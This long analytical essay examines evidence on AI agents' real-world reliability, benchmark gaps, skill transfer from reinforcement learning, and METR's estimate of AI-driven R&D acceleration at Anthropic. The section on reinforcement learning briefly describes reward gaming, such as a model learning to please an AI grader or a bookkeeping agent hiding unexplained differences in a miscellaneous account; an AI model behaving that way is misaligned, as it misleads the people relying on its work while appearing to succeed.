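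Some evidence for the top of the table doesn't rely on a classifier. OpenAI's researchers have been posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Presumably people asked for less help because they needed less of it from colleagues.

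Researchers value the agents despite the failures. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). An agent that fails most of the time can still save time overall. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, and writing the request and checking the result take her half an hour. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time and she does the task herself whenever it fails, she spends 4.4 hours on average (0.5 + 0.65 × 6), a saving of more than a quarter. If writing and checking took more than 2.1 hours, she would be better off without the agent.

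Heavy use is therefore good evidence that agents are helpful, but not that they are reliable. Checking can also take longer than it first seems. TechRadar reports that some seemingly finished tasks contained mistakes that took people a lot of work to correct, and the researchers complained of "AI slop". If the classifier counted any of those tasks as successes, the published success rates are too high.

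### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam thinks that data of this kind refute the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For OpenAI he gets about 16 minutes, after raising the published success rates to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. For Google he gets about nine minutes, from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

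Naam compares these figures with 80% horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates are 33 times as long as the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Multiplying the real figures by these ratios gives benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's. So an agent that benchmarks suggest would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a whole working day would be that reliable on the company's own work only for tasks that take about a quarter of an hour. Naam finds an even larger gap, of more than a hundredfold, between the real figures and the original *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI would by now be completing software tasks that take people months.

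Naam doesn't accuse the forecasters of carelessness. They had no data on real work when they built their models, he writes, and both METR and *AI 2027* had acknowledged that benchmark times might differ a lot from real ones. METR has also been making its tests messier, most recently in the update by Kinniment and colleagues, published the same day as his essay. But he argues that the gap is much larger than people had allowed for, and that forecasters should now rely on the new data.

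### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap may come from how the tasks were timed. METR's engineers are new to each task, and an expert could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times are for its own experienced staff, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take METR's engineers well over two hours, which would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about three.

However, this explanation depends on whose time OpenAI is estimating, which its September description doesn't specify. The company defines difficulty as the time that "a human" would take, as estimated by an AI classifier. That human could be someone who has worked on the code for years or a competent programmer seeing it for the first time. If the estimates are usually for the newcomer, METR's times and OpenAI's are already comparable and the whole gap remains. OpenAI could find out by timing some of its researchers on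 a few hundred tasks and comparing the results with the classifier's estimates.

Impossible requests shorten an agent's 80% horizon more than its 50% horizon, because an 80% standard allows fewer failures. Suppose one request in ten is so vague, or rests on such a mistaken assumption, that no worker could satisfy it. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent would then have to succeed on 89% of the possible ones. At the rate at which success fell with length in OpenAI's October figures, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of nearly three, and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4.

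Naam has already adjusted for this at OpenAI, so it can't also explain the remaining gap there. He describes no such adjustment for Google. It is also debatable whether a measure should exclude ambiguous requests at all. If a request contradicts itself, the sender is at fault. But when the owner of a small firm says "sort out the van lease", a good bookkeeper asks which lease and what is wrong with it. Coping with unclear goals is part of real-world generality, so excluding every unclear request leaves out some of what should be measured.

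The mixture of easy and hard work also shortens the 80% horizon. No single horizon describes an agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. It might succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks that take hours, yet fail at more than a fifth of even the shortest serving-code tasks. A manager who knew this could give the agent the monitoring work despite the 16-minute average. Naam's figure is therefore a poor guide to what agents are worth today, but a fair one for the first milestone, because that requires near-certain success in many fields, not just the easiest.

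The choice of tasks probably makes the gap between benchmarks and real work look smaller than it is. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers can choose not to delegate tasks they expect an agent to do badly. High-level planning, for instance, made up only a tiny share of the text that agents produced at OpenAI. If researchers had to delegate a random sample of all their work, the agents' success rate would very likely fall.

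Together, these adjustments could plausibly reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between three and ten, or leave it almost unchanged. They seem very unlikely to eliminate it.

### Whether the gap is growing

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would put real work about a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam goes further and claims that real work is falling further behind. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

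The published figures for March and October allow a rough check. The middle of the 2-to-4-hour band, measured in doublings, is about 2.8 hours, and the middle of the next band is about 5.7 hours. Fitting METR's curve through those two points for each month gives:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min | 2.6-fold |
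| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original trend of doubling every seven months. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but show little sign of having become more dependable on short ones. If that is right, forecasters who look at the 50% horizon and Naam, who looks at the 80% horizon, both describe the same data correctly.

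The lower row is much less certain than the upper one because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape for tasks about ten times shorter than those in the two bands. It is also sensitive to small errors. If the March success rate for 4-to-8-hour tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would have been about six minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. An error of that size is quite possible. With 50 sessions, the minimum OpenAI set for its September chart, a 13% success rate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, though the November figures may be based on far more sessions. Naam also got 16 minutes, but the match is partly a coincidence because his figure includes an adjustment and the table's doesn't.

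Slow growth at 80% would count more against consistent agents arriving soon than against the forecast for 2027 and 2028. None of the methods in the AI Futures Project's November update extends METR's horizon directly. Most start from how much AI speeds up research, and an agent can speed up research without being dependable, as the researcher with the six-hour task shows. An AI company can rerun an experiment if an agent gets it wrong, while the firm that paid the wrong supplier may not get its money back.

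Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time. This is a share of the company's work, while OpenAI's 46% is a rate of success on tasks that people chose to delegate. Anthropic's figure therefore doesn't show how often Claude succeeds, since an agent could lead a small share of the work and still complete nearly every task it attempts.

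### Two tests built from paid work

Two outside tests from autumn 2025 show how much the result depends on which parts of real work a test includes. Both are too old to describe current agents, but they came out within weeks of each other, so they tested models of the same generation.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval launched, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2.

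The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for money, including animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

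Most of the difference between "just under half" and 2.5% probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, and the agent gets the relevant files and a full description at the start. Many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the agent had to look at its own output and find what was wrong. Some submissions were incomplete or had files that wouldn't open. A client also judges a project as a whole, so one missing room can make an otherwise good set of plans unacceptable.

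Neither test includes a client who changes her mind halfway through. GDPval gives the model one attempt and no chance to ask questions, which makes the task harder in one way. But it also supplies a well-written brief, so the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants. In office work, writing that brief is often a large part of the job.

### What happened to developers' working time

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR measured AI's effect on real work directly by timing programmers on similar tasks with and without it. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

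The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it than without it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Waiting for an agent can feel easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to be cautious about surveys, including OpenAI's poll of 28 researchers.

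The setting was also unusually hard for AI. The programmers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant, and the projects had unwritten standards for style and documentation. In METR's benchmark, by contrast, the people are new to the task and a program scores the result, so the same models could do well on the benchmark and still slow down an expert.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025. The programmers who returned took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true benefit was larger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI. This selection bias will get worse as agents improve.

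### Data that would settle the dispute

OpenAI could measure how much of the improvement comes from better agents, rather than better delegation, by saving a random sample of requests, with the code and files as they stood at the time, and giving them to each new model. If October's agents completed 46% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks saved in March, the rise in the completion rate would have come from better agents. If they completed only 30%, much of the rise would have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

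Companies could also help by publishing success rates for short tasks, separately for each type of work, so that forecasters wouldn't have to guess the 80% horizon from tasks that take hours. If agents still failed at one in five 15-minute jobs a year from now while finishing most day-long ones, Naam would be right that benchmarks are a poor guide to dependable work. If their failures on short jobs halved every few months, the gap would matter much less, because performance on real work would be following benchmark performance with a delay.

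Neither kind of data would cover work outside AI companies, where people are less used to writing precise instructions for an agent and files are less organized. Developers can usually tell within minutes whether a program runs. An accounting firm could collect the same records, but it would have to wait longer before counting a success, because a wrongly recorded van lease may go unnoticed until the following spring's audit.

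## Whether skills trained on checkable tasks carry over

Quick feedback matters for training AI as well as for measuring it, because a model can practise a task millions of times only if a computer scores each attempt. If practice on code and mathematics also improves a model's judgement, general intelligence could follow soon after models succeed in those fields. If it doesn't, companies will have to find a way to train models for each remaining kind of work.

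### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning on a checkable task, the model attempts the task, an automatic test scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In one common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares each score with the average:

change in the model ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

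Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score, and p is the probability that the model produces that attempt. The last term, ∇ log p, is the direction to change the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the attempt more likely.

Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug, and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score gives the two successes a factor of +0.75 and the six failures a factor of −0.25, so the program makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, or all eight pass, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. The problems therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it never succeeds.

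The formula works for any task that can be scored, not just code, but the difficulty is getting enough scores. Suppose training takes 100,000 scored attempts. If each test takes ten seconds, a hundred computers can score them all in under three hours. An expert who spent an hour on each would need 50 working years. And if it takes two years to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, spending more money won't produce the score sooner.

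A company can have another AI model do the grading instead, which is fast but trains the model to produce whatever the grader rates highly. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this, though the result may not be what the user wants. Even an exact test can reward the wrong thing. A bookkeeping agent trained only to make the accounts balance could learn to put every unexplained difference into a miscellaneous account, which would leave the owner knowing less than before.

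*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that by October 2025, companies were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all the major general-purpose models. It found striking gains where answers are easy to verify. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the top score had risen from about 5% to 25% in under a year, and models have since improved much further. The range of subjects shows that the gains weren't confined to code and mathematics. However, the exam's questions all have known answers, so it can't show whether the gains extend to tasks that don't.

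Some evidence also suggests that the gains can be narrow even within programming. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models can't use external tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent training hasn't focused on working without tools. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

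If skills don't carry over, AI's abilities will become more uneven as training continues. Suppose a job has one checkable part and one part that needs judgement, and a model has a 50% chance of getting each right. It completes the job 25% of the time. Training then raises its success rate on the checkable part to 95%. If its judgement stays the same, it completes the job 48% of the time, and even a 100% success rate on the checkable part would raise that only to 50%. If its judgement improves equally, it completes the job 90% of the time.

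### METR's judgement tasks

METR's original tasks provided little evidence on whether skills carry over to tasks that are hard to check, because a computer had to be able to score them all. In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that a computer couldn't score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

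The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. The results for designing evaluations are less clear. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal gives the same ratings, but under a summary stating that no model cleared the bar.

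These statements are compatible if a design can meet the bar without being useful. A competent design could still have a flaw that would make METR's researchers start again, or it could be sound but add nothing to the tests METR already has. The safest reading is that the best models improved noticeably in a year but still produced nothing that METR wanted to use.

METR has too few judgement tasks to tell how fast models are improving at them, and a rating such as "borderline" can't be extrapolated the way a time horizon can. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. The philosophy task is also hard to score because philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. A model that disagreed with the human scorers would presumably lose marks even when it was right.

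*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a much longer test of judgement. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate those questions and write their own papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both.

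The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Their own AI reviews found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

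So the agents could often recognize a good idea or a serious flaw but didn't act on it. Some of their failures had little to do with judgement, such as breaking strict limits on the paper's length, which a program could have checked. The test covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. According to the accompanying paper by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the test used Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

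AI has done better at some other tasks that require judgement. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave discusses a paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who claim that language models review academic papers better than people do. Both people and AI models judged the reviews, and the AI reviews scored higher on nearly every measure, at far lower cost. Musgrave thinks the paper overclaims. But when he gave it to Claude Opus 5.5, he found that the model's criticisms confirmed and extended his own, so he apparently trusts its judgement to some extent. Reviewing is probably easier to learn than research, since a reviewer has to find faults in a finished paper but doesn't have to decide what to do for the next six months.

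### The proofs of autumn 2026

On the day METR published its update, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Lean checks the steps, but people still had to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement and doesn't rely on an unproved assumption.

The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of proved mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement exactly matches the definition already in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the files, and Andrew Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independent checking programs also accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann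 Hypothesis* (2026), two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

| Reported result | Independent checks | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo | Publication and general acceptance by mathematicians |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | Included in Sutherland's checks | Versions for wider families of functions |
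| A much shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis | None mentioned in Zvi's report | Confirmation from outside Anthropic |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | None mentioned in Zvi's report | Confirmation from outside Anthropic |

The last two rows come from Zvi, who reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Under its normal rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its prize only after a proof has appeared in an eligible publication, at least two more years have passed and the proof has gained general acceptance, so the delay is no reason to doubt the proof. Christiano's claim that AI made more mathematical advances in October than the field had in a decade is much harder to confirm because it depends on judging how important many results are. OpenAI's 88-hour solution to another prize problem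 deserves as much confidence as the Riemann proof only if outsiders have checked it as thoroughly.

Claude worked on the Riemann proof with Alpöge, who says in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, over about six weeks. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that he gave most of his direction earlier, when it was least clear what to try. He admits that he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

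### What the contrast shows

Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while no model designed an evaluation that METR wanted to use. This contrast is only weak evidence about whether skills carry over, because models have an advantage in mathematics apart from training.

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a good answer, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If a program can recognize the good answer, the failures only use computing time. Otherwise, somebody has to read all 300 or accept one that is almost certainly bad. A model can therefore produce a famous proof in a field where programs check the answers, yet produce nothing useful with the same skill elsewhere. Alpöge reports that his work with Claude generated more than 250,000 pages, and METR's staff could hardly have rated that many pages of proposed evaluations.

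That advantage also exists in real work, so the difference in results is real. An employer who can't easily identify the best of 300 drafts needs a model whose first draft is good. But the advantage also means that a model could have better judgement than METR's results suggest, and that better ways of selecting answers might help even without further training.

Tasks also don't divide neatly into those a computer can score and those it can't. Code for running models is fairly easy to test, yet OpenAI's agents succeed at only 25% of the work on it, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs. Searching for a proof also requires judging which intermediate results are worth pursuing, so training on proofs gives a model practice in one kind of judgement. It is unclear how far that judgement carries over to other tasks.

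### Learning after training ends

A bookkeeper needs only one correction about the van lease, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. One copy of the weights may serve thousands of firms, so a change based on one firm's corrections would affect all the others and might reveal that firm's private information to them. Training on a few new examples can also damage old skills. The developer tests a particular version before releasing it, so a model that changed every day would need continual retesting.

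Developers use several substitutes, which help explain how agents became useful even though GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test:

| Substitute | How it helps with the van lease | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Long context: the model rereads the earlier record | The correction is still in front of it | The record eventually gets too long and costly to reread |
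| Written notes | The agent writes "van lease: use account 7400" | The agent has to know what will matter later |
| Retrieval: the harness searches stored documents | A search for the supplier finds the old e-mail | The agent has to realize that there is something to look for |
| Periodic retraining | A later model handles leases better in general | It takes months, and one firm's rule may be wrong for another |

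Suppose the firm produces 20,000 tokens of invoices, e-mails and entries each working day, or five million a year. A model that can read a million tokens at once can hold only the last ten weeks. For anything older, it depends on notes and searches, which preserve facts much better than skills. A bookkeeper who has seen a manager's expense claims for two years may sense that one is odd before she can explain why, and that sense is hard to write down. Notes can also lose useful information, which may be why GPT-6 Astra did worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes.

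Retraining could build such skills into the weights, but it brings back the problem of scoring. A company with a million hours of agents' bookkeeping still has to work out which entries were right, and auditors will find only some of the mistakes. If judgement learned elsewhere carries over, a model could check much of this work itself. If not, the company needs accountants to do it, and continual learning in each profession will be slow and expensive.

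Measuring learning on the job would take a test that lasts for weeks. The research agents had only six days, and their test wasn't designed to measure improvement, although their failure to change course after the first day isn't encouraging. A better experiment would give an agent one firm's accounts for twelve weeks, with a supervisor who corrects its mistakes. A second agent would do the same work but lose its notes and records every Monday, and a newly hired bookkeeper would also do the work for comparison. The researchers would count errors on new cases similar to the corrected ones. If the first agent made far fewer of those errors than the second by week twelve, and its error rate fell about as fast as the bookkeeper's, the substitutes would be good enough for this job, whether or not the agent's weights changed.

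### General skill or separate feedback

People who expect skills to carry over think that training on mathematics and code teaches general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction and trying another approach. A large model's training text also contains many examples of good human judgement, and training on checkable tasks may help the model apply them. They also expect larger models and a wider range of training tasks to gradually close the gap. The improvement on METR's evaluation-design task gives this view some support, because Anthropic probably did not train Opus 5.5 specifically to satisfy METR's staff. But Anthropic may well have trained it on similar research tasks graded by humans or AI, in which case the improvement could have come from that feedback.

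The opposing view is that each field needs its own feedback, because good judgement depends on knowing what tends to go wrong there. Zvi's description of GPT-6.2 Astra fits this view. He credits the model with "very high intelligence" but finds it poor at working out what the user wanted, a problem he had thought was in the past. If better problem-solving reliably improved judgement, a smarter model shouldn't have got worse at this. But the evidence is one blogger's assessment and other users' complaints rather than a controlled test, and OpenAI may have changed the training in a way that harmed this skill.

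It is hard even to judge how well AI writes. Zvi considers AI remarkably bad at prose, but quotes Dan Hendrycks calling Google's Gemini Neon great at it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he also quotes, prefers Astra for writing but values Gemini's judgement about experiments. She finds that it highlights the right results and sometimes suggests follow-ups she hadn't thought of. That is close to the research judgement METR wants to measure, but it is one person's experience.

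An AI company could test the two views. It would take several models of different sizes and give one copy of each a lot of extra training on mathematics and code only. Experts in law, management and experimental science would then compare the copies' work in those fields with the originals', without knowing which was which. If the extra training improved judgement in those fields, and improved it more in larger models, that would support the view that skills carry over more as models get larger. If judgement hardly changed until the company added feedback from each field, and feedback in law didn't improve judgement in management, that would support the opposing view.

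Outsiders could get weaker evidence by giving the same judgement tasks to each new generation of models and counting how many of the results experts would use. If METR's staff adopted, say, a quarter of the evaluations that models designed in 2027, it would be hard to argue that models' judgement always lags years behind their coding. If the staff still adopted none after two more generations of models, while AI kept proving famous conjectures, forecasters would have good reason to make a separate forecast for each profession, with programming well ahead of bookkeeping.

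## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Bookkeeping may lag well behind programming today, but it could catch up soon if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that when consistent agents arrive, general intelligence is four years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. If progress is now 1.4 times as fast, the wait is 34 months, and at 1.9 times it is 25 months. If the pace is double the old one and doubles again every six months, the wait is less than 14 months. The first half-year brings one year of progress at the old pace, the next half-year brings two, and the last year's worth takes about six weeks. So the time between the two milestones depends heavily on whether the pace keeps rising.

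### Workers, research programmes and capability

AI can speed up a worker much more than it speeds up the research programme she belongs to, or the growth in what the company's models can do. Take an invented researcher who spends 20 hours of her 40-hour week coding. AI makes the coding five times as fast, so she finishes a week's work in 24 hours. But her team's chips can still run only 100 experiments a week. The team can now prepare 167 and run the most promising 100, which might raise the number of useful findings by a quarter. Suppose also that half of the company's progress comes from better methods and half from training on more chips, and that its supply of chips grows no faster than before. Capability then grows only an eighth faster:

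| Measure | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker: hours needed for a week's work | 40 | 24 | 1.67 |
| Programme: useful findings per week | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Capability: index points gained per year | 10 | 11.25 | 1.125 |

The amount of code is an even worse guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa applied several economic models to the eightfold figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity, provided the code was as good and as concise as before.

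A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could only double the output of both. An eightfold rise means that people are using code differently, perhaps to try many more ideas. Another reader described testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that by the third quarter, the average engineer at Anthropic was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If that figure is comparable to the eightfold one, code output grew more than fivefold in one quarter, but there is no sign that research output grew that much.

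### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on capability comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it saw, including test scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods over time, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

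METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of this is invisible from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. Mowshowitz says adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

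The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, although Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version came out near 2. METR's overall estimate, a doubling with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, applies only to well-specified tasks. Most of the team accepts it, but some disagree.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, an estimate the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. If the index used to rise by ten points a year and now rises by 20, AI would account for about eight of the extra ten. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because Claude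 became able to write code unaided for hours around the time the scores started rising faster.

However, METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has stayed at about double since then, AI's contribution must have grown just as those other causes faded. That could have happened, but it would be a coincidence. Alternatively, the pace may have been rising during the year, and METR saw signs of this in some of its data.

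Employees also report a speedup, but their impressions are weaker evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) warned in May that surveys tend to give higher figures than experiments do. Also in May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was little help in judging risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

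The interviews are more useful for understanding how AI helps. One researcher credited promising new directions to the way "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In this example, AI is assisting human researchers rather than replacing them. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports the same. Researchers did speak of "signs of life", however.

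### What readers must take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the public version can't see key intermediate measures, METR's estimates of how fast training methods improved, or the details of its work on bottlenecks. They can follow the argument from the index scores, but they have to trust METR on the 80% figure and on its conclusion that nothing obvious will slow progress. METR acknowledges that this is far from ideal.

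Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR worries about. That is a serious reason, but it would justify withholding almost any evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

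METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

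Anthropic had incentives to report both faster and slower progress. It was preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But it had also set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI by the time it reaches that threshold.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already reached the company's early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic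 has since stated in a share-sale filing that it has crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the dispute is better evidence of how a company reports an awkward result than of the pace of research.

### Doubts about the estimate

Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' failures, attributes part of the faster rise in scores to Mythos's much larger training run, because a larger run usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the finding more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but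 outsiders can't check his claim without that evidence.

METR also got 1.4, using a different method, when it included models from every developer. It suggests that Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, so that some of the later rise was catching up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was 20% below its normal rate, the true acceleration is about 1.5 rather than 1.9. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding, but testing it against public data convinced him.

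The index covers tasks with checkable answers, which is a larger problem for forecasts of general intelligence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, where hard mathematics has more influence. Coding and agent skills matter most for speeding up AI research, but they may not carry over to tasks that need judgement. METR says it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-defined tasks.

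The estimate may also be too low. METR's list of limitations (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) gives as one reason that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the world. Mathematics scores, for instance, have not started rising much faster, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and now says he was seriously wrong. The evidence justifies a substantial change in forecasts about AI research, but a smaller change in forecasts of when an agent could keep a firm's books.

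### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research once and then not raise it further. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pace keeps rising only if each doubling takes less time than the last. Whether this happens depends on how much harder the next improvement is to find and on the supply of chips.

Suppose that each doubling in the quality of a company's software doubles the amount of work its automated researchers can do. If chips don't limit them, research output doubles too. If the number of chips is fixed, output might rise only 1.4-fold. The table shows how long the next doubling takes compared with the last:

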